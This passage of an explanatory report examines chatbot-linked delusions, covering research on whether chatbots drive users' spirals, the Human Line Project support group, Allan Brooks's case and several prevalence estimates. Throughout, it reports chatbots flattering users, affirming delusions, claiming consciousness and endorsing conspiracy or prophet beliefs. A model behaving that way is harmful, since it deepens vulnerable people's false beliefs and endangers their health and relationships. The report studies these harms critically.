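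The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Praise appeared in 65 per cent of replies, but GPT-4o may have praised people nearly as often when they asked for help with a cover letter. Logs from heavy users who stayed well would show whether the people who spiralled received unusual replies or reacted unusually to ordinary ones. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of simulated users, had a comparison group. Delusional language increased only in the simulated users with a history of it, and the increase was much smaller when the chatbot's replies took the user's current level of such language into account. This suggests that both the user and the replies matter, but simulated users may not react as people do.

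### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the spiral

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), some members of the same team, used nearly all of these messages to test whether a delusional message from the chatbot helps to predict one from the user, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. If the chatbot had only echoed its user, its messages should have added little to the prediction.

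A delusional message from a user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot had more effect on the user. The chatbot's earlier replies had the strongest influence overall, on its own later ones. In about a quarter of its messages, its earlier delusional statements raised the odds of another at least sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages had an effect that large less than 3 per cent of the time.

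If this is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that has once called itself conscious may keep doing so because that fits the conversation so far, even when the user has stopped asking. Such consistency is normally useful, and Biesma needed it to talk to Eva, one of his characters. But it could also have led the chatbot to repeat the claim about a "spark-like consciousness" long after the evening it first appeared.

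The method cannot rule out other causes. A user's worsening illness might lead both to more delusional messages and to more questions that bring out delusional replies, which would make the chatbot seem more influential than it was. An experiment could separate the effects of the illness from those of the chatbot, but it would mean trying to make people deluded. About a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional were not delusional by the human raters' standard. The software also used the three previous messages when labeling each one, which may have made delusional stretches look longer and more continuous than they were.

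Mehta and colleagues also counted only the replies in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion. They did not examine what happened after it refused or corrected the user, so their results cannot show whether plainly telling users "I am not conscious" would have ended the spiral or only annoyed them.

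## What is the Human Line Project, and does its support help?

The Human Line Project is a Canadian non-profit that runs an online support group for people who have had delusions linked to chatbots and for their families. It also collects accounts of harm, shares data with researchers and puts members in touch with lawyers. AFP calls it the world's most prominent support group for these delusions. Its founder, who had no background in medicine or technology, started it after a relative came to believe that a chatbot was conscious.

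### How the project began

In March 2025, Etienne Brisson was a 25-year-old in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, who coached small businesses and managed crews of student house painters. That month, according to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), a relative emailed the family to announce that he had developed a sentient AI capable of love. He called it AlisS and hoped to build a business on it. Within a week he had cut off everyone except Brisson, whom he wanted to work on the project. Brisson's mother called the police, who found that he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital.

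The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* identifies the relative as Brisson's uncle, an accountant in his fifties. He had no history of mental illness, and neither article gives a diagnosis. Like Biesma, he kept talking to his chatbot in hospital. When he wrote that the doctors had locked him in for 21 days, it replied, "I'm here, my love." Patriquin saw screenshots of this exchange.

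Brisson looked for help and found very little. He wrote two questionnaires, one for people who had been through something similar and one for their friends and relatives, and sent them to people who had posted about such experiences on Reddit. He told NPR that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). About ten replied, and six of the replies involved a death or a hospital stay. This convinced him that the problem was huge, but people who post about such an experience and then answer a stranger's questions have probably had a worse time than most people who go through one.

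Patriquin and The Hustle both date the project to March 2025. Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, dates it to that summer. Both dates may be right if Brisson began collecting stories in March and the support group took shape in the summer. The group began as a chat among four people, including Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario. Brooks's own spiral started in May 2025 and lasted about three weeks, so the four are very unlikely to have met before the end of that month.

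The chat outgrew Reddit and moved to Discord, an app for group text, voice and video chat. Dupré counted around two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 in November. NPR also reported about 200 in January 2026, AFP reported 300 in May, and The Hustle reported about 400 in the middle of the year. Not all members have had a spiral themselves, since the group includes relatives and a few clinicians and researchers. The project counts the harm reports it receives separately. According to The Hustle, about 20 people attend the group's meetings each week, or one member in 20. Some of the others use only the text channels, and some have probably stopped taking part.

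### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Brooks, then 47, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions about recipes, his divorce and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 his son wanted a simple explanation of pi, and Brooks asked the chatbot. The conversation moved to number theory and physics. Eight hours later he asked whether he was crazy, and ChatGPT replied that he sounded like someone asking "the kinds of questions that stretch the edges of human understanding".

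He was sceptical at first. He told NPR that when he pointed out that he had never finished high school, the chatbot replied that it was probably great for the discovery to come from someone with a unique perspective. The story then grew to include claims that his new mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens, and that the formula had made ChatGPT sentient and able to ignore its rules. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* also mentions a levitation beam and a force-field vest.

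Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, which is more than 14 hours a day. The conversation ran to over a million words, according to Fortune (2025). He stopped eating, his work suffered and he spent less time with his sons. He contacted the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them about the danger to the world's computer systems. Brooks is almost certainly the 47-year-old in the review by Augustin and colleagues, so the two should not count as separate cases.

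Throughout this time he kept asking for "reality checks", according to *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling* (Longmore, 2025). But he was asking the same chatbot in the same conversation, where many earlier replies had already treated the discovery as real.

Nobody he had warned wrote back, and he began to doubt his belief. He then opened a new chat with Google's Gemini and asked it precise technical questions. Gemini eventually replied that what he described was not possible. He took this reply back to ChatGPT and used each chatbot's answers to challenge the other until ChatGPT told him that none of it was real.

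Gemini users can spiral too. The man who panicked over "Xia" was using Gemini, and so were some of the group's members. Gemini probably helped Brooks because the chat was new and held none of the replies that had built up his theory. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, also said that chatbots can have difficulty correcting course in long conversations.

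Anyone can try the same check by describing an idea in an empty chat, preferably with another company's chatbot, and asking what is wrong with it. It works best when the idea has a technical answer. If Biesma had asked Gemini whether Eva was conscious, a "no" would only have given him two conflicting answers from chatbots. The user also has to want to know whether the idea is wrong. Brooks did by then, because the authorities' silence had already shaken him. Evidence changed his mind within about three weeks, so his belief may have fallen just short of a delusion in the strict sense, although he says he fully believed it.

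By Brooks's account, when he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that keeping the user engaged was its number one priority "at all costs". He now regards chatbots as machines built to manipulate people. The reply is poor evidence for this, because ChatGPT had no special information about OpenAI's business decisions, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will probably agree with an angry one too. The good reason Brooks had to distrust its claims about encryption also applies to its claims about itself.

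After the spiral ended, Brooks felt ashamed and had suicidal thoughts. A therapist later told him that he had symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, though he has no formal diagnosis. Brisson had found him on Reddit and sent him a questionnaire. Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who knew exactly what he meant. Brooks became the project's first employee that autumn (Patriquin gives September, The Hustle October) and now runs its online community. He is also suing OpenAI.

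### How the group works

At first almost anyone could join the support group. Some people who were still in crisis posted long, often chatbot-written messages about their delusions, or argued with other members that their own AI was alive. The Hustle also mentions trolling by defenders of AI. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in.

New members write an introduction explaining why they have come and can read everyone else's. Chatbots told many of them that they were uniquely gifted and had a duty to protect the world. This claim is much less convincing to someone who has just read the same thing in a stranger's introduction. Someone using a chatbot alone at night doesn't see these accounts. Some newcomers say nothing for days, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone off.

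The group has separate channels for "spirallers" and for friends and family, because the two need different things. Someone who has just come out of a spiral often wants to go over it in detail, including what the chatbot promised and what its invented terms meant. Relatives may find this unbearable. The marriage of one moderator, known as Dex, ended after his wife began communicating with what she believed were spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. He told NPR that the hardest members for relatives to deal with are those who are recently out but still speak of their chatbot with reverence.

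Relatives and spirallers still meet in most channels and on a general weekly video call. Moderators think both groups benefit. Relatives learn how much the chatbot made spirallers feel important and closely listened to, though Dex admits this made him wonder what he had failed to give his wife. Spirallers see what their behaviour does to a family. James, a moderator from upstate New York who once spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, said these conversations showed him where he would end up if he didn't stop. He also values the group's disagreement and slow replies, which he didn't get from the chatbot.

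Relapse is common enough that the moderators routinely message anyone who disappears to make sure they know they can come back. Brooks describes people who join half convinced, go back to the chatbot, and return three days, a week or ten days later. The group also has meetings four times a week, an art session, and channels for pictures of pets and meals. Members are online at all hours, partly so that someone who is lonely at three in the morning has an alternative to the chatbot. Chatting at night could keep someone who is becoming manic from the sleep they need, though another member can at least tell them to go to bed.

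The moderators say the group's support is not therapy, although they sometimes deal with emergencies. Dupré describes a mother who sat at the top of the stairs in her son's house while he screamed and threw things in the basement. He was using methamphetamine as well as ChatGPT. She texted suicide hotlines and Dex, who kept her company by message. Dex could not treat her son, but she says he helped her a lot.

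Brisson and Brooks both say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Brooks finds scientific delusions easier to dispel than spiritual ones, because a formula can be tested and shown to be wrong. He has also met people who no longer need the chatbot because they now see their delusion in everything. The group can do little for them directly, and the video screening may keep them out, so it has to rely on their families.

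### The LEAP method

404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man called David whose friend thought he had found a flaw in physics and sent David thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations about it. David said talking to his friend was like talking to a member of a cult. According to the article, no handbook exists for such conversations. Brisson recommends that families use LEAP, an older method for talking to people with psychosis. The American psychologist Xavier Amador developed it after years of arguing with his brother, who had schizophrenia and did not think he was ill.

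The letters stand for listen, empathise, agree and partner. The relative tries to keep the person's trust long enough to get them help, not to win the argument about the delusion. Suppose Anna now believes she must free the lighthouse keeper by the end of the month. Her sister has already shown her the first message, which only made things worse.

This time Anna's sister asks what will happen at the end of the month. Anna says the company is going to delete him. "So you think he'll be gone," her sister says, "and that you're the only one who can stop it." Her sister is listening and repeating what she hears so that Anna can correct her. Then she empathises: "That sounds frightening. I wouldn't be sleeping either."

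Anna asks whether this means that her sister believes her. This is the most delicate moment, because a yes would be a lie and a flat no could end the conversation. "I see it differently, and I could be wrong," her sister says. "But you've hardly slept since Sunday, and you look worn out." Anna admits that she is exhausted, so they have something to agree on. Her sister then offers to help with that, saying, "Let's see the doctor about the sleep. I'll drive you." Anna can accept without conceding that the keeper is imaginary, and a doctor will see her.

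LEAP can look like sycophancy because both are very warm and rarely contradict the person. But Anna's sister never confirms that the keeper is alive, whereas a chatbot playing him does so in every message. A tired relative could easily slip from LEAP into sycophancy, and saying "you might be right about him" would do real harm. LEAP also takes time, which a family may not have if someone is about to hand over their savings or has stopped eating. Brisson's mother called the police, and she was probably right to, given the state they found her relative in.

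AFP and The Hustle both describe LEAP as a method people use for psychosis, but neither cites a trial of it. Even good results in schizophrenia would not show whether it works here, because Anna can go home and tell the keeper about the conversation, and he may reply that her sister is trying to keep them apart.

### Earlier and parallel groups

Some descriptions of the Human Line Project call it the first international support group for people with AI psychosis. The closest competing claim is in AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025), a press release from Nashville dated 15 December. The collective's founder, Paul Hebert, had been through his own chatbot crisis early that year. The release says that no peer support was available on the web and that people had to learn unfamiliar platforms to get any. This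 may be a criticism of Discord, although Discord also works in a web browser.

The Collective's peer community was due to open in early 2026, by which time the Human Line Project had about 200 members. The Collective can therefore claim to be first only in the sense of being "survivor-led", since Brisson is a relative rather than a survivor. Even that is debatable, because Brooks was one of the support group's four original members.

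The Human Line Project may well be the first international group for this problem, though smaller or non-English groups could have escaped notice. Groups for similar experiences existed before it. The Hearing Voices Movement, which began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s, has long run groups in many countries where people who hear voices discuss them with each other.

### Money, lawyers and researchers

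By November 2025, Brisson and his 22-year-old vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had put $65,000 (presumably Canadian) of their savings into the project and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. About 15 people, including volunteers, were working for it at that point. In mid-2026, Brisson told The Hustle that money from his earlier businesses could fund the project for another year and a half, after which it would need other income.

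Besides offering support, the project has spoken to lawmakers in the United States and Canada. Brisson wants the courts, and then governments, to force AI companies to change their products. "Litigation is probably the only way to get change," he told Longmore. In March 2025 he contacted Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, an American non-profit, and he later referred Brooks and others to her.

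The project has also become an important source for research. It passed some of the chat logs to Moore and colleagues, and Patriquin reports early work with Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), including Brisson, analysed 185 reports from the project's online form. The project removed names and other identifying details before sharing the reports, and it took no fee. The clinicians at King's College London coded and analysed the reports without the project's involvement.

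These roles can conflict. The group tells newcomers that they are not crazy and that the same thing has happened to others, which Brisson thinks relieves their shame, and it probably does. But a lawsuit depends on showing that the chatbot caused the harm, and some members may also have an illness such as bipolar disorder that will return without treatment. A person in Biesma's position, who already doubts his diagnosis, could take the group's account as a reason to stop his medication. There is no report of this happening, and the project does refer people to mental health professionals, but a study of the group should still look for it.

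### The evidence that it helps

Moderators and members say the group has kept several people from having a breakdown. The published stories give more support to the idea that learning about a similar case helps people recognise their own delusion. Brooks got out of his with Gemini's help before the group existed. James was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognised himself. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, had been talking to ChatGPT from six in the morning until two at night. He saw Brooks on CNN, noticed that the chatbot had made both men very similar claims, and got in touch.

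Adam Thomas, a former funeral planner from Oregon, began to have doubts the night he locked himself out of the van he was living in, and he joined the Human Line Project later. Biesma began to have doubts in hospital. AFP presents its interviewees as members of the group but does not report when Biesma joined or whether it helped him.

In most of these cases, people began to have doubts before they joined the group. Hearing another person's story seems to have prompted those doubts for at least two of them, and possibly for Millar, who read about another Canadian. The project deserves some credit for that, because it puts members in touch with journalists. The Discord server itself seems mainly to offer company afterwards, when people have lost a marriage or a job and feel too ashamed to tell their friends. That may well prevent relapses, but journalists tend to interview members who stayed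 and did well, and nobody has published figures on those who left.

Brisson's uncle shows how long this stage can last. He left hospital in mid-April 2025 and came to accept that the chatbot had caused his psychosis, but in November he was still using ChatGPT occasionally. By mid-2026 Brisson described him as recovering but still ashamed, and perhaps still wishing AlisS had been real.

Trials of peer support for other severe mental illnesses are modestly encouraging. In 2014, Lloyd-Evans and colleagues pooled 18 trials with 5,597 participants and found little or no evidence that peer support reduced symptoms or hospital admissions. They found some inconsistent evidence that it improved hope and people's sense of control over their lives. Many of the trials were of poor quality. In a 2008 Dutch trial by Castelein and colleagues, 106 people with psychosis either joined a peer group or went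 on a waiting list. Those in the groups gained more social contact and support. These groups are the closest match to the Human Line Project, although a nurse sat in on them.

The most encouraging result comes from an English trial by Johnson and colleagues (2018) of 441 people who had just left the care of a mental health crisis team. Half worked through a recovery workbook with a trained peer worker, and half received only the workbook. Within a year, 29 per cent of the first group had returned to acute care, compared with 38 per cent of the second. But the peer workers were paid, supervised and helped people one-to-one, and the participants had a range of diagnoses, so the trial gives little reason to expect the same benefit from the Human Line Project's Discord server.

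No known study has measured outcomes for people supported by the Human Line Project. The closest evidence is the 185 reports, of which only eight mention recovery and 30 describe symptoms that were still going on. This does not amount to a 4 per cent recovery rate, because none of the 13 questions on the form for relatives is about whether the person got better or had any contact with the group, and many people presumably filled it in while the crisis was still fresh. A cheap first step would be to write to the same people a year later. The project would have to do this, because Morrin and colleagues at King's received no contact details.

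## What do the cases from 22 countries show?

When The Guardian published Biesma's story in March 2026, the Human Line Project had gathered cases from 22 countries. By early May it had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to BBC reporting summarised in Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. One case is enough to add a country to the list, so as few as nine new cases could explain the rise from 22 to 31.

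The cases vary a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) explains that people use "spiral" for unhealthy emotional attachments and mental health crises as well as for breaks with reality. The most serious cases include forced hospital stays, broken marriages, disappearances and deaths. The figure of 414 is therefore not a count of people who had delusions, let alone of people who went to hospital or died.

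### How cases reach the project

Brisson found the first cases by writing to strangers on Reddit. People now also come to the project themselves, some after learning about it from the press. An article from the Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who had a mental health crisis while talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A few months later, after he had recovered, he came across an article about Brisson's group while scrolling through headlines.

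The total therefore depends partly on publicity. Even if the same number of people fell ill every month, an interview on CNN would bring in more reports. The Guardian's article probably brought in more too, which may explain some of the nine extra countries. The project is Canadian and much of the coverage has been in English, so a ChatGPT user in Indonesia is less likely to hear of it than one in Ohio.

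People also have to blame the chatbot before they report a case. A man who thinks he would have become manic anyway has little reason to fill in a form about chatbot harm. Someone who is still certain that his chatbot is alive has even less reason, so his case reaches the project only if a relative reports it.

It is unclear how much checking the reports receive. Moderators screen new members of the support group by video call, which cannot confirm a medical history. No one is known to have published a comparison of the reports with hospital records. The King's College London researchers who analysed 185 reports could not have made one because the reports were anonymised. Mistakes in details, such as when the symptoms began, are more likely than made-up stories.

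Duplicates are another problem. If Anna and her sister both described Anna's belief in the lighthouse keeper, the project would have two reports of one case. Staff might notice, but a researcher who received the reports without names could easily miss the duplication. Some people also appear in more than one collection. The BBC found 14 people who described delusions after using AI, and some of them belong to the Human Line Project. The project also supplied some of the chat logs in the Stanford study of 19 users. SPIRALS, a Stanford project that collects harmful experiences with chatbots, may well hear from some of the same people. Adding these totals would count some people two or three times. SPIRALS does invite people to send their chat transcripts, so researchers can check what the chatbot produced.

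The share of people with no earlier mental illness is especially hard to establish. Jim had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties, but he had never had psychosis or mania. Whether he counts as previously ill depends on whether the form covers any psychiatric diagnosis or only psychosis. Bipolar disorder also often goes undiagnosed for years, so "no history of mental illness" may only mean no known diagnosis.

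### What a collection of reports can establish

Medicine has long used reports of this kind. In Britain, patients and doctors can report suspected drug side effects through the Yellow Card scheme. A cluster of similar reports can alert the regulator to a danger that the trials missed. But the reports alone can't show how common a side effect is, because most people who have one never report it.

The Human Line Project's collection of cases shows that the problem is not confined to one country or one chatbot, and that people who had never met described very similar experiences. The earliest reports are the best evidence of this similarity, because the people who sent them had little chance to read one another's stories.

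Such material is also a good source of ideas about how chatbots might do harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, accepts this but concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The collection doesn't show how common such cases are. If its 414 cases were the only ones in the world, there would be about one for every two million weekly ChatGPT users, which is certainly too low. If the project hears of one case in ten, the true number is 4,140, and if it hears of one in a thousand, it is 414,000. Nobody knows which is closer. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, calls for studies that follow whole populations over time, because only these could show how many people become ill.

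### How many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania

OpenAI has data on far more users than any support group. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.01 per cent of messages contain such signs. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 per cent amounts to 560,000 people a week (800 million × 0.0007).

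The company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review its definitions, and used the guides to measure how often the signs appear in real conversations. It calls the result an initial estimate that may change significantly as its methods improve.

False alarms, which OpenAI mentions in a footnote, are one reason for caution. When a condition is very rare, even an excellent test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, really is in an emergency of this kind. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 other users would add about 480,000 false alarms. The total would match OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, but six out of seven of those people would not be in an emergency. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post gives no real ones.

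The detector could also miss people. Much of what Biesma wrote to Eva, for example, may have looked like fiction or romance. OpenAI has a separate category for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it estimates affects 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people. Biesma might have fallen into that category, or into both, since they overlap.

It is also unclear how many people the estimate would cover over a year. The total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and 29 million if they were different people each week. The actual number must lie between the two, but OpenAI has not published the figure needed to work it out.

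### How many cases to expect without chatbots

Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or mania. Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) reviewed 73 studies and found that about four people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder in a given year. Merikangas and colleagues (2011) surveyed 11 countries and found a similar yearly rate for bipolar I disorder, the form that involves full mania. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, about 3.2 million have a psychotic disorder in a given year and about 3.2 million have bipolar I disorder. Some people have both, so the combined total is at most 6.4 million.

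Most of these people are not acutely ill in any given week. But if about one in eleven of them showed signs of the illness in messages to ChatGPT, OpenAI would arrive at 560,000 even if chatbots had never harmed anyone.

New cases are also common. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 800 million people, that is more than 200,000 a year, or about 4,000 a week. So even if ChatGPT had no effect, thousands of its users with no history of psychosis would become psychotic every week. ChatGPT's users may be younger than average, which would raise the number, because psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood.

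This doesn't rule out harm from chatbots either. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is far below the 0.8 per cent of people who have one of these illnesses in a given year, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT protects its users. The first figure counts people whose messages show signs of an emergency in one week, and the second counts people who meet the criteria for an illness at some point in a year. Chatbots could be making some of the 560,000 ill, making others worse and having no effect on the rest, and we couldn't tell from the total.

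OpenAI probably already has the data to publish the weekly rate of users showing signs of psychosis for each version of its models, including the flattering one of April 2025. If the rate among the same users jumped when that version was introduced and fell when it was withdrawn, that would be evidence that the chatbot's behaviour affects the risk of psychosis. The company's post compares how often its models reply badly to users in distress, but not how many users of each model show signs of psychosis.

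### Cases in hospital records

Hospital records have a clear advantage over both counts because a clinician has examined each patient. A widely cited Danish study used such records. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched the notes of all the nearly 54,000 patients whom one Danish region's psychiatric services treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied at their request. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, discussed any disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients.

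Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly concerned delusions. Six concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five concerned eating disorders, for example in patients who used a chatbot to count calories. The study also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Østergaard, who had warned years earlier that chatbots might feed delusions, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. There are probably more, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search covered only one product by name. The study can't show how many more, and the researchers stress that it also can't show that the 38 patients would have done better without a chatbot.

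The most recent estimate appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. This is the American study of 215,712 patients that Psychiatric News covered. The team kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes and discarded chance matches. This left 73 people:

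- For 28 patients, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Bergson and colleagues call this AI psychosis.
- Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not record any chatbot use.
- The other 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis make up 0.013 per cent of the medical centre's 215,712 mental health patients. The figure is low partly because only people with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, while the total includes everyone who received mental health care, many of whom presumably had depression or anxiety. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. As in Denmark, the notes record chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it or a clinician asked.

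Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot roles that Torous and his colleagues proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. They could not classify the remaining case. A co-author role would be hard to recognise without the chat log, so its absence from clinical notes is weak evidence that there were no such cases. Torous considers catalyst cases the truest form of AI psychosis, and this large medical centre recorded three of them in more than three years.

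### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose team included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk. One of these was "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs.

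The severe grade applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In some, Claude told users that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods. These claims resemble the persecutory and grandiose delusions in the Human Line Project's stories. But the severe grade also covered made-up information, so some of the 1,140 conversations may have been unrelated to delusions.

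The team also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a minimum, because people may act on a belief after they close the chat and never mention it. The team looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing this figure by the rate of severe conversations does not show that 63 per cent of severe conversations did harm.

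In the team's own test, more than 95 per cent of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because Claude could grade a conversation as severe when a person would call it moderate and still pass. Severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could change their rate considerably.

One person can also have many conversations. The 19 people in the Stanford study had about 250 each. Converting the share of conversations into a share of users therefore requires knowing how many conversations the affected users had.

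| Source | What it counts | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | One week |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | 38 of nearly 54,000, or 0.07% | Almost three years |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 28 of 215,712, or 0.013% | More than three years |
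| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | One week |

Three of the four results are close to 0.07 per cent by coincidence. They don't confirm one another, because they measure different things in different groups over different periods. Bergson and colleagues mistakenly write that their figure, 0.013 per cent of patients, "converges with" OpenAI's figures. It is close only to OpenAI's 0.01 per cent, which is a share of messages.

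### Whether the problem is growing, and who is most at risk

Several of these counts have risen over time. The Human Line Project keeps cases in its total after people recover, so the total can only go up. Mentions of harmful chatbot use in the Danish notes also increased, but Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up a little over half of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis.

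The Claude study also found a rise. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe risk increased between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different kinds of people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust chatbots more. The problem may well be growing because far more people use chatbots, but none of these figures can show whether the risk to each user has changed.

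Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This fits the stories of people who loved their chatbot while they were spiralling and complained about it only afterwards. A company that relies on complaints will therefore hear about the harm late.

The best-known cases involve middle-aged men. Biesma was about 50, Millar was 53 and Brooks was 47. But journalists chose these stories, so they may not show who is most at risk. The Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were also mostly men, 19 out of 28, but half of them were under 28. The age difference may come from how the cases were found. A hospital study will find many patients at the age when psychotic disorders usually begin, and middle-aged people with a job and savings may be more likely to talk to reporters than to become long-term patients.

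The clearest pattern at Vanderbilt was that 17 of the 28 patients, or 61 per cent, were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18 per cent of patients who used chatbots harmlessly and 29 per cent of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of a psychotic illness makes people especially vulnerable to chatbots. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions about recent behaviour when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so hear about chatbots more often.

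A first episode of psychosis can follow other mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Biesma, who says he had no history of mental illness, would have been unusual among them.

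## Did ChatGPT cause Biesma's illness?

ChatGPT may well have triggered Biesma's illness or made it worse, but no public evidence shows that he would have stayed well without it. The question is hard to answer partly because "cause" can mean several things. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, quotes Karthik Sarma, a trainee psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who calls the question of cause a "chicken and egg" problem.

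### Four explanations

Sarma describes three ways in which chatbot use and psychosis might be linked. Separating people who were already vulnerable from people who were not gives four:

- New illness: the chatbot made someone ill who had no particular vulnerability.
- Trigger: the person was vulnerable, and the chatbot set off an episode that might otherwise have come years later or never. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* lists more familiar triggers, such as a strong drug, a break-up or a bereavement.
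- Worsening: an episode was already on its way, and the chatbot made it come faster or hit harder.
- Symptom: the mania came first, and the long conversations were a sign of it. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Explanation | Timing | Sleep | Content | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
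| New illness | Heavy use comes first, in someone with no earlier mood episodes | Normal until the chats cut into it | The chatbot supplies many of the main ideas | Follows the end of the chats, with no later episodes |
| Trigger | Heavy use comes first, but there may be milder episodes or ill relatives in the past | Lost to the chats, then no longer needed | Either side may supply the ideas | Takes longer than stopping the chats, and other triggers can bring the illness back |
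| Worsening | Small changes in mood come before heavy use and large ones after it | Already short, then shorter | The user starts the ideas and the chatbot develops them | Stopping the chats helps, but only partly |
| Symptom | Mood changes first | Less needed from the start | The user also has grand plans that don't involve the chatbot | Follows treatment, even if the chats continue |

The predictions about sleep depend on the distinction psychiatrists make between needing less sleep, as people with mania do, and wanting sleep but not getting it. If Anna talks to her lighthouse keeper until four and is exhausted the next day, the chats are depriving her of sleep. If she instead gets up at six and cheerfully repaints the kitchen, she may be manic. Lost sleep can also trigger mania in people who are prone to it.

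Heavy chatbot use sometimes begins after the illness does. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started medication before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have helped to keep it going.

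### How well the explanations fit Biesma

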